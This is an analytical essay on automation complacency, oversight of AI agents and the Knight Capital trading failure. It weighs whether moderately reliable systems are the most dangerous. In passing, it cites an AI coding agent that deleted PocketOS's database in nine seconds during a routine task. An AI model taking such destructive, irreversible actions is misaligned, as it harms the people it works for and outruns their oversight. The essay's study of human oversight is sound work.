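Higher stakes can increase losses even when vigilance plays no part, as with floods. A levee makes people feel safe, so they build more behind it. *A flood damage allowance framework for coastal protection with deep uncertainty* (2019) calls this the "levee effect" and notes that new development can increase the remaining flood risk over time. *Trade-offs in the design and communication of flood-risk information* (2022) warns that the effect may amplify losses if the levee fails. If a levee reduces floods from one every ten years to one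 every 100 years, but the property behind it becomes 20 times as valuable, average yearly losses will double.

People may also give machines important work earlier than experts expect. The Caches to Caches essay *Valley of AI Trust*, by a robotics researcher, quotes a prediction that society would accept self-driving cars only when they caused a thousandth as many deaths per hour as human drivers. But many people were using Tesla's Autopilot well before anyone had shown such an improvement. The essay argues that a system should have to earn trust again each time people give it a wider range of work.

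Some evidence suggests that AI agents are being given more valuable work. By comparing tasks with freelance job postings, Anthropic estimated that the value of the typical task people gave its coding agent, Claude Code, rose about 25 per cent between October 2025 and April 2026. If the potential harm rose by the same amount and the miss rate did not change, expected harm per task would have increased unless errors became at least 20 per cent rarer. But a task's value is only a rough guide to the harm it could cause. The PocketOS agent, for example, was doing a routine job when it deleted the company's database.

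People also leave these agents alone for longer. In another analysis of Claude Code, Anthropic found that the longest one in 1,000 stretches of work between user messages grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. They grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Anthropic thinks growing trust was probably another. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom.

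Experienced users may know better which tasks are safe, so this doesn't prove that they are too trusting. Many companies still keep agents under close control. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites a survey of 86 systems in use, 68 per cent of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

### Average harm and the worst case

In the first table, the watched and near-perfect systems have the same expected harm, but the watched system's accidents would be more frequent and less severe. In a million decisions, people would miss about ten of its errors, each doing 1 unit of harm. Over the same number of decisions, the near-perfect system would have roughly a one in ten chance of making a single error that did 100 units.

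Average harm can therefore fall while the worst accidents get worse. Norman (2014), in *The Human Side of Automation*, similarly expected partly automated cars to have fewer but bigger accidents. Macroresilience's *The Control Revolution and Its Discontents* (2012), an essay about automation and the economy, warned that people may adapt to a better algorithm in ways that leave a disaster as likely as before but larger.

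The difference matters because the competence argument is about catastrophes, not average harm. Suppose that only an accident of 100 units counts as a catastrophe. The trusted system does the most harm on average, but only the near-perfect system has enough authority to cause an accident that large. A peak in average harm is therefore not evidence that middling systems cause catastrophes.

If people gave the trusted system the same authority as the near-perfect one, it would cause about 50 catastrophes in a million decisions instead of 0.1. So the reply holds only if people hand over country-sized responsibilities too early, and a modest increase in responsibility isn't enough.

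### Other kinds of middle

The peak in the model depends on reliability, but people may trust a system because of its capability, so a system that becomes more capable without becoming more reliable can be more dangerous. Suppose a new version of the watched system can do much harder tasks but still makes an error in one decision out of 100. If people are so impressed that they give it the same stakes as the trusted system and check it as little, its expected harm will be 0.05, which is 100 times that of the trusted system and 5,000 times that of the previous version.

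Some common measures make this mistake easier. The Decoder mentions METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, could complete tasks that take people nearly five hours, with a 50 per cent success rate. The estimate is useful for comparing models, but a company that needs a task done correctly every time should not treat it as evidence that the model can work unsupervised for five hours.

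Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, show that more capable AI help can reduce what people produce. In their model, a worker decides how hard to work before knowing whether the AI will succeed. If the AI's successful outputs get better but its chance of success stays the same, the worker expects to need less effort. When the AI fails, there is less human work to fall back on. Under some conditions, this loss outweighs the gain from the better outputs. The model is about productivity, but the same behaviour would be dangerous in a job where poor work could hurt someone.

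Human-factors researchers often mean another kind of middle, where a machine does most of a job and a person does the rest. Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, argue that this arrangement causes most of the problems. The machine handles the easy periods, and the person has to take over at the hardest moments with little recent practice. This can happen even if the machine is perfectly reliable at its own part, so evidence about partial automation doesn't always apply to a machine that does the whole job but sometimes makes mistakes.

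### Avoiding the peak

Young and Stanton propose a "cliff-edge" principle, under which people stay in control until automation can take over the task completely, and then hand it over in one step. In the meantime, the same technology can support them. For example, a car could warn its driver about the distance to the vehicle ahead instead of controlling the speed itself.

Waiting has a downside, as Young and Stanton acknowledge. If an imperfect system makes fewer serious errors than the people it would replace, keeping it out of use lets avoidable accidents continue. It is also hard to know when a system is ready. Showing by testing alone that its error rate is below one in ten million takes about 30 million decisions without an error. An AI could make these decisions while a person stays in charge and none of them are carried out, but the test would then miss any problems that arise only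 when the AI's decisions take effect.

Aviation regulators limit how dangerous a failure may be at each level of reliability. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance on the safety of aircraft systems, the average probability of a failure per flight hour should be no more than about:

- one in 1,000 for minor effects, such as slightly more work for the crew
- one in 100,000 for major effects, such as physical distress or possible injuries
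- one in ten million for hazardous effects, such as serious injury to a few passengers
- one in a billion for "catastrophic" effects, which here means several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

No single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The allowed failure rate falls by a factor of 100 with each step up in severity, so expected harm rises only if the next level is more than 100 times as bad.

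A similar rule for AI could limit *S* × *p*, the expected harm if nobody catches any errors. Since the miss rate cannot exceed 1, actual expected harm would stay within this limit however complacent people became. In the first table, *S* × *p* falls from 0.01 for the watched system to 0.001 for the trusted one and 0.00001 for the near-perfect one, so actual expected harm peaks in the middle only because the watched system has such a careful overseer. But applying the limit reliably requires an accurate estimate of *p*, and AI developers cannot yet estimate very low error rates as well as aircraft engineers can.

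### What the reply has to show

The model shows that accident risk can peak at middling reliability, but not that it does. For the reply to be right about catastrophes, several things have to be true of real people and systems:

- People catch nearly all of an unreliable system's errors. If they already miss many of them, improving the system will probably make them safer even if they become careless.
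- Over some range, *S* × *m* rises faster than the error rate falls. An experiment described by Harvard D3, in which recruiters did better with a 75 per cent accurate AI than with an 85 per cent accurate one, suggests that complacency alone can sometimes be enough.
- People give middling systems enough authority to harm a whole country. Evidence about coding agents doesn't establish this, because grid operators and armed forces may be more careful than software companies, or under more pressure to hurry.
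- Systems spend long enough in that position for an error to get through. A model that makes one dangerous decision a year and is replaced by a far more reliable one after six months has little time to cause an accident, whereas one that makes thousands a day may have one within a week.

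## Do people watch a good machine less carefully than a bad one?

The dangerous-middle reply works only if people catch nearly all of a bad machine's errors and far fewer of a good one's. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation of why this might happen. It discusses industrial plants where a computer runs the process and an operator takes over when something goes wrong. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who therefore gets the hardest cases but little practice.

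An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly, with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots, corrects, and overshoots again. The operator's skill fades without use, so someone who has watched a computer do the job for years may be a novice again on the day it fails. The plant is also likely to be behaving strangely that day, so the job needs more skill than usual.

Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who has to take over suddenly can't do that.

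Even highly motivated people lose focus after about half an hour of watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic control system can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

Some of these problems have little to do with reliability. If a computer makes decisions too quickly for a person to follow, nobody can check them as they happen, whether it is right 90 per cent of the time or 99.99 per cent. But reliability does affect how much practice operators get and how closely they pay attention, because they often have to step in when a machine fails every day.

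### Experiments in simulated cockpits

Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that automation complacency makes people miss failures. They had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed either low or high for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

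After about 20 minutes, people with the steady routine caught far fewer of its failures. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gives the detection rates as 33 per cent with steady reliability and 82 per cent with changing reliability, which means people missed failures nearly four times as often with the steady routine.

This is strong evidence that people stop checking a predictable machine, but weaker evidence that they check a good one less than a bad one, because the experiment compared steady reliability with changing reliability. The effect disappeared when monitoring was the participants' only task, and they caught failures very efficiently however reliable the routine was. Complacency in this experiment looks more like a decision about where to spend limited attention than like laziness.

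Another 1993 experiment, by May, Molloy and Parasuraman, compared different levels of reliability. People caught more failures when the routine was less reliable, as the dangerous-middle reply predicts. But even with an unreliable routine, they caught fewer than people who did all the monitoring by hand. This counts against the reply's assumption that an unreliable machine keeps its overseers alert.

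The machines in these early experiments failed much more often than a real autopilot. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, used more realistic levels of reliability in two studies. People flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching other displays for failures. In the second study, he tested whether they would notice a single failure over three sessions. People put more trust in the more reliable systems, and those who trusted the automation more monitored it worse. Monitoring of highly reliable systems also kept getting worse as people gained experience. In the published version, *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (2007), Bailey and Scerbo conclude that complicated displays make the problem worse.

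People also follow bad advice from machines, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students flying a simulated aircraft without a decision aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of the test events. Students with an aid responded correctly to 59 per cent of the same events when the aid failed to flag them. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, they usually followed it, even though their other instruments showed the error.

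Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. Practice alone does not eliminate complacency, and working in a team does not eliminate automation bias.

### When machines do more of the work

A machine can become more helpful by doing more of a job, without becoming more reliable. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the view that automating more of a job improves results while the machine works but worsens them when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which is higher if the machine recommends an action than if it only displays information, and higher still if it also carries out the action.

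Their evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. For each experiment, the meta-analysis compared the ranking of systems by degree of automation with the ranking of people's performance, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical). More automation tended to go with better routine performance (an average of 0.51 across 16 experiments) but worse performance after the automation had failed (an average of −0.34 across nine).

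The second result is less consistent than the average suggests. Only five of the nine experiments found that people performed worse after a failure when there was more automation. The six experiments that compared machines that give information with machines that choose actions gave a figure of −0.90 for performance after a failure, but this appears to come from only two of them, because the others did not measure it.

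Most of the participants in the earlier studies were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant's control room. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling failures, and it improved their understanding of the situation. The researchers warned against applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex work.

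Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment hadn't tested their claim. The automation was a computer system that guided the crews through procedures, and it worked throughout the experiment. The fault the crews had to handle was in a valve in the plant. A working assistant might well help people deal with a broken valve, but that isn't evidence of what they would do if it gave them the wrong procedure. Wickens and colleagues also doubted that eight crews in each condition were enough to detect a difference, and pointed out that the crews reported feeling more out of touch when more was automated.

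This is a good reply, though it only shows that the experiment was a poor test. Wickens and his colleagues accept that it is still unknown whether the effect occurs in real, complex workplaces. Evidence from trained professionals is particularly important for catastrophes, because they, rather than students, will be running systems like the power grid.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The recruitment experiment mentioned earlier is the best-known evidence that a better AI can produce worse decisions. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each for a software engineering post. He told them to judge applicants only on mathematical ability, so that he could check their decisions against the applicants' scores on an international test. Each recruiter got advice from a perfect AI, a good one or a worse one, or got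 no advice, and knew which.

Recruiters with the worse AI were more accurate than those with the good one. They spent longer on each application, followed the advice less automatically and got better at using it over time. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect. Their independence made them more accurate when the AI was mediocre but less accurate when it was perfect, because they overruled correct advice.

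Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, reads the results as showing that recruiters were right 72.3 per cent of the time without AI, 75.4 per cent with the worse AI and 74.4 per cent with the good one. Working alone, the worse AI was right 75 per cent of the time and the good one 85 per cent, so the company would have done best by using the good AI without recruiters.

Inattention can't fully explain these figures. If recruiters had accepted all of the good AI's advice, they would have been wrong in 15 per cent of cases. They were actually wrong in 25.6 per cent, so they must have rejected correct advice in at least 10.6 per cent of cases.

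Collins doubts that the result would replicate. The recruiters read slightly different descriptions of the two AIs (for example, one performed "very well" and the other just "well"), and any of these differences could have affected them. The worse AI's advantage was clearest on a measure that combined recruiters' decisions with their confidence, and even there it was only just statistically significant. He has more faith in the finding that recruiters with a better AI spent less time and effort.

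### A model with a peak

Dell’Acqua also proves that accuracy can be lowest when an AI is moderately precise. In his model, an applicant is either good or bad, and the AI produces a score *s* between 0 and 1. Good applicants tend to get high scores and bad applicants low ones, and a number *a* measures how strongly. At *a* = 1 the scores are useless, and as *a* grows they become perfect. If half the applicants are good, the chance that someone with score *s* is good is:

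*s*^(*a* − 1) ÷ [*s*^(*a* − 1) + (1 − *s*)^(*a* − 1)]

The recruiter can accept what the score suggests or put effort into investigating, which is worthwhile only if the score leaves enough doubt. The table shows what happens if the recruiter investigates whenever there is more than a 10 per cent chance that the AI is wrong about an applicant.

| AI's own error rate | Decisions left to the AI | Final errors if investigation never fails | Final errors if it fails 5% of the time |
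|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 20% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 12.5% | 59% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| 3.1% | 90% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 0.03% | 0.04% |

The third column peaks as the dangerous-middle reply predicts. With a useless AI, recruiters investigate everyone and make no mistakes. With a moderately good one, they trust it often enough to make some mistakes, and with an excellent one, their trust does little harm.

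But this depends on assuming that a recruiter who makes the effort is always right, which Dell'Acqua assumed to keep the mathematics simple. If a careful recruiter is wrong just one time in 20, the peak almost disappears, as the last column shows. His own recruiters were wrong more than a quarter of the time when working without AI.

### What people believe about the machine

People decide how carefully to check a machine based on what they believe about it, which may have little to do with how it performs. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents identified aircraft in a military scenario and could change their answers after hearing from an AI or a human adviser.

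People who knew least about AI were slightly too reluctant to use its advice. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most. So the risk may be highest among users with middling knowledge, as it may be with machines of middling reliability, because these users know enough to be impressed by AI without knowing what goes wrong.

Respondents also reacted differently when the survey described the adviser as highly competent, whether the adviser was an AI or a person. But they only read a description, and had no chance to watch a machine succeed 1,000 times and then fail. The study is better evidence of how far people trust a new system than of how their trust changes after years of using it.

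People can also trust a machine too little. In experiments published in 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make forecasting errors were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. This supports one part of the dangerous-middle reply, that people are wary of machines that visibly fail. It also means a blunder can make people reject a machine that would have prevented other accidents.

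### Doctors and programmers

Wrong advice from AI misleads doctors, including experienced ones. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from an AI. The least experienced group classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

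Qazi and colleagues ran a similar trial in Pakistan in 2025, in which 44 doctors worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for those who received the original advice. All 44 had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers.

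Some evidence also suggests that doctors lose skill after they start using AI. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced specialists at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, the specialists found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the drop. But the drop fits Bainbridge's prediction well, and it happened within months.

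Programmers who rely on AI may never learn to find errors in code well enough to supervise the AI. In a randomised trial that Anthropic published in 2026, 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. In a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant scored 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code.

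Anthropic has reported that, outside experiments, users of Claude Code approve 93 per cent of its requests for permission. New users let the agent approve all its own actions in about a fifth of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in more than two fifths.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests may be harmless. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They may have stopped checking each step and started watching for signs of trouble, which could be a better use of their time. But this works only if they can see the trouble in time to prevent the damage, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database did it in nine seconds.

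### Adding more reviewers

Adding more reviewers may not make up for inattentive ones because reviewers, like other defences, multiply each other's protection only if they are independent. Suppose three people would each miss 10 per cent of errors when working alone. If they stay as careful when working together, one error in 1,000 gets past all three. If they relax because the other two are checking, and each miss half, 125 do.

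People check less carefully when someone or something else has already checked. In a 2023 experiment by Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 42 people inspected pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the other half saw boards that a robot had already inspected and marked. Near the end, the robot missed five defects. People working alone found 4.2 of these on average, and people working with the robot found 3.3. Both groups spent about as long looking and covered about as much of each board, so the people working with the robot seem to have looked without paying full attention, a lapse that timing them would not have revealed.

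*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. A reviewer who signs a form without reading it can still stop a project, but sees no reason to because the sensing step is missing. On this account, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and this can happen with an AI far below human ability.

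### Do misses rise faster than errors fall?

Complacency alone can create a peak in harm only if, as a machine improves, the share of its errors that people miss rises by a larger factor than the number of errors falls. Most of the experiments above can't show whether this happens, because they compare good advice with bad, or help with no help. They don't measure how the share of missed errors changes as errors become ten or 100 times rarer.

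The clearest figures come from research on visual search without an automated assistant. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff look for weapons in X-rays of luggage, and varied the share of pictures that contained a tool.

| Pictures containing a tool | Share of tools missed | Tools missed per 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
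| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

People got much worse at finding tools as the tools became rarer, but when tools became 50 times rarer, the miss rate rose only about fourfold, so the number missed fell by more than 90 per cent. People already missed 7 per cent of tools when they were most common, so the miss rate could not have risen more than about 14-fold, which is too little to offset a 50-fold drop.

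Radiologists show a similar pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe reported in 2013 that radiologists missed 12 per cent of cancers in a test where half of the mammograms showed cancer. They missed 30 per cent when the researchers slipped the same images into their normal work, where cancer is rare. The miss rate was two and a half times as high, which is a serious loss of accuracy but a small change compared with the drop in how often cancer appeared.

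In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined 20 studies of automated aids and found that people did worse with aids that were right less than about 70 per cent of the time than with no aid. Above that level, people generally did better as the aid became more reliable.

Dell'Acqua's recruiters are the main exception, but a doubtful one. When the AI's error rate fell from 25 to 15 per cent, the recruiters' own error rate rose by one percentage point. Much of that rise came from rejecting good advice, so it doesn't show that they missed a larger share of the AI's errors.

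There is good evidence that people miss a larger share of a machine's errors as it becomes more reliable, but hardly any that this share rises faster than the number of errors falls. A peak in accident risk would probably have to come from people giving better machines more important work.

The experiments may still underestimate the problem, because most lasted hours or days and skills can decay over years. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned the job by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. An organisation might switch to a better machine and get excellent results for a decade, while the people who could have caught its worst errors retire.

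### Training and planted errors

Warnings don't seem to help much. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias, and 20 hours of training did not protect the Pakistani doctors from it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, are more optimistic about training combined with better design and procedures. Their evidence is case studies of Tesla's Autopilot, airliners and military air defence, in which it is hard to separate the effect of training from other differences.

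People check a machine more carefully after seeing it fail than after being told that it can fail. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people learned to run a simulated plant with help from an automated adviser. Those who saw the adviser fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, but still did not check everything they should have.

Regular practice helps too. Bainbridge suggested giving operators manual control for a short period in every shift, and in a 1996 experiment Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found that people caught more of an automatic system's failures after ten minutes of doing its job themselves. Such practice is easy to arrange unless the job is one that no person can do, or do quickly enough.

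Organisations can also plant errors, as Yin and colleagues propose for AI's written work. Airports already insert pictures of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, then tell screeners that the pictures were tests. Wolfe and his colleagues found that people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of frequent targets with immediate feedback.

Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make a control system fail deliberately, because operators would stop trusting it. She cites a study in which people had a computer's help but still made all the decisions themselves, so the help only added to their work and made the results worse. Her objection is strongest for a machine running a live process and weaker for an airport scanner, where the screener learns within seconds that a weapon on the screen was fake and nothing has gone wrong.

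A company can plant wrong figures in a report because it knows what they look like, but planted errors, like simulated emergencies, can't include a type of failure that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge's answer was to teach operators general problem-solving strategies instead of set responses to known faults. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would get so little practice on the job. Owners will also find that expense hardest to justify for these systems, since the operators almost never have to do anything.

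## What does the Knight Capital trading failure show?

On the morning of 1 August 2012, an automated system at the brokerage firm Knight Capital traded shares by mistake for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Popper (2012), in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, cites an estimate that Knight accounted for 11 per cent of all trading in American stocks between January and May that year.

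The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated the failure. Its 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, gives the most detailed account of what happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

### The order router

The system was a router called SMARS. When a customer wanted to buy 5,000 shares, for example, the router received this "parent" order and sent one or more "child" orders to exchanges, depending on how many shares were available. It had to stop once it had bought 5,000.

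An old part of the router, called Power Peg, relied on a function that counted the shares already traded. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function earlier in the router's sequence of steps, so Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete. Knight did not retest Power Peg afterward.

In July 2012, Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. An order with this flag would run the new code on an updated server, but would run Power Peg on a server that still had the old code.

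Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring anyone to do so.

When the market opened at 9.30 a.m. on 1 August, the seven updated servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders however many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders had been filled, but did not pass this to the router.

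While handling 212 customer orders, the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. That is about 19,000 trades per order and nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back.

### Missed warnings and missing limits

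Knight could have caught the mistake before the market opened at 9.30 a.m. Some customers had sent orders for trading before the opening, and these also passed through the router. From about 8.01 a.m., another Knight system sent a group of staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff did not usually read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

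When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that the system could not match to a customer order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on this account but had not connected it to anything that could stop the router. The unwanted positions eventually totalled about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. At their average rate of growth, they would have passed $2 million in about a second.

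The program staff used to monitor positions did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already. It also gave no automatic alerts, and its reports were late and inaccurate when trading was heavy. The account held positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the new ones were coming from.

The router lacked a simple check that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. One safeguard restricted order prices, but it did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

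Knight had no procedures to guide staff in an emergency like this. Its technology team looked for the fault while the router continued trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This was understandable, since the new code was the obvious change, but removing it made those servers run Power Peg too.

*Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced) reports that the New York Stock Exchange contacted Knight within minutes of the opening. Traders at other firms could not understand why nobody had used a kill switch, a command that immediately stops a firm's automated trading. The exchange's trading volume did not peak until 9.58, when it was six times the recent average.

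Knight lost about $10 million for each minute the router ran, so if someone had stopped it after one minute, the loss might have been close to one Knight had already survived. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used data from a weekend test to quote prices on Monday morning. Knight then changed the system involved and added a check of the test data to a list, but did not examine whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

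### The market access rule

The SEC had already foreseen this kind of accident. Its *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) adopted the market access rule, which requires firms that trade directly on exchanges to have controls designed to stop orders from reaching the market if they appear to be mistaken or would exceed the firm's financial limits. The SEC gave the example of a faulty algorithm that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

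Firms had to comply with the rule from July 2011. Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied it. But the review mainly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, instead of certifying that its controls complied. The SEC found that the wording was a drafting error and that he believed the controls were adequate.

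Knight's failure is a problem for the selection version of the competence argument, because the firm had reviewed its controls and installed the new code in stages. But the exchange's programme did not begin until 1 August, so the earlier stages could not show how the servers would handle the programme's orders in live trading. Testing one server chosen at random would also have had a seven-in-eight chance of missing the fault. A much simpler precaution might have worked, since the SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the accident.

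Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) said this was its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3 per cent of the trading loss, so for a firm that cared only about money, the loss itself was a much stronger reason to prevent such accidents.

### Harm without intelligence

Power Peg had no goal of its own and did not understand the market. It kept repeating a step because the part that should have stopped it was missing. Yet it nearly destroyed a large company, which is strong evidence against the causal version of the competence argument at the level of a single firm. The router did not need the skill to acquire power, because Knight had connected it to the market and let it trade with the firm's money, and it traded so fast that a simple fault became extremely expensive.

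The argument needs the premise that only highly competent systems can cause a catastrophe, and the Knight case makes that harder to believe. A defender could reply that the case shows the danger of stupid systems, and that a more intelligent router would have detected that it was trading thousands of times more shares than customers had ordered. That may well be right, but it doesn't support the premise.

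The case is weaker evidence about harm to whole countries. Knight's loss was less than a tenth of the estimated cost of the CrowdStrike outage, and most of it fell on one company's shareholders.

### Was the router in the dangerous middle?

Some of the facts fit the dangerous-middle reply. Knight had used the router for at least nine years, and it was one of the firm's main systems for sending orders to the market. The firm relied on people to notice problems but gave them a monitoring program without alarms. We would expect this from people who no longer thought the router was likely to fail.

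But the reply is about how people's behaviour changes as a machine becomes more reliable. The SEC did not find that Knight once had better controls on the router and dropped them after years of good service. Some other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing code, while the router's group had none. That could be the result of overtrust or of ordinary neglect. To tell which, we would need to know whether firms with less reliable routers supervised them more carefully.

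The fault also differs from the errors in the reply's simple model, in which a machine makes many decisions and gets a few wrong. At Knight, people left old code in place, changed it without testing it and missed a server during installation, and the machine then made the same error millions of times. The failure was in installation and controls rather than the machine's judgement. Even a complete record of the router's errors since 2003 would not have revealed the danger, because Power Peg had not been used in that time.

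Knight's earlier accident is a problem for the reply. If visible errors keep people alert, losing $7.5 million should have made the firm more careful. The same trading desk made more mistaken trades in the months before August 2012, and Knight still did not look closely at the router. But the desk used a different system, so staff may not have seen its errors as a warning about the router.

### Why the market survived

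The accident badly disrupted some stocks. In 37 of them, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading. But the market as a whole was calm, and WGBH (2012) reported that the Dow Jones index of leading shares was up about 0.25 per cent at 12.45 p.m.

Luck was probably part of the reason. Knight's unwanted purchases and sales differed by only about $350 million. If the fault had made the router sell all 154 stocks, it would have pushed all their prices down, and other traders might have mistaken the fall for a reaction to bad news.

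Safeguards also helped. BenefitsPRO's *Knight Capital Crash Speeds SEC Rulemaking* (2012) reports that Mary Schapiro, then head of the SEC, credited both the circuit breakers for individual stocks introduced after the 2010 Flash Crash and clear rules on which trades an exchange could cancel. The Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms’ shares* (2012) reports that the New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, where prices were at least 30 per cent away from the day's opening price.

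Knight therefore had to honour most of its mistaken trades. The firm asked the SEC for relief over the weekend, according to Lincoln Daily News (2012), but the SEC refused. Schapiro later explained, in Financial Planning's *Schapiro*, that there was no good reason to "socialize the losses" across the market. The refusal protected those who had traded with Knight in good faith and gave other firms a reason to check their own systems.

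The failure also nearly put Knight out of business. Popper reports that its shares fell 32 per cent on the day of the accident and 63 per cent the next day. Knight Capital Group (2012) acknowledged that customers and trading partners had lost confidence in it and that the resulting cash shortage could have threatened its survival. Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the unwanted shares at a discount, and a group of investors provided $400 million in return for Knight shares at about $1.50 each. Knight merged with one of those investors, the trading firm Getco, the following year.

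Knight's customers could send their orders to other brokers. The damage was financial, so other companies could absorb it, and much of the money Knight lost went to the traders on the other side of its deals. If an accident burned out a country's electrical transformers, the lost electricity would not go to anyone else.

### Changes to the rules

The accident prompted the SEC to hold a meeting with the industry in October 2012, where participants suggested that exchanges should have kill switches of their own. Exchanges have since introduced them, as DTCC's *NSCC Market Risk Controls Industry Report* notes. An exchange's kill switch is useful because it does not depend on the firm's staff, who may be busy trying to repair the fault. DTCC, whose subsidiary clears US share trades, still wanted further mandatory controls, so that the industry would rely less on limiting damage after an accident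 had begun.

In November 2014, the SEC adopted Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity, rules intended to make important market technology more reliable. They covered about 44 organisations, including the stock exchanges, but the SEC declined to extend them to brokers in general, according to Mondaq. In 2023, the SEC proposed covering more of the market's key participants, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025, according to LexBlog's *SEC Formally Withdraws Various Proposed Rules* (2025).

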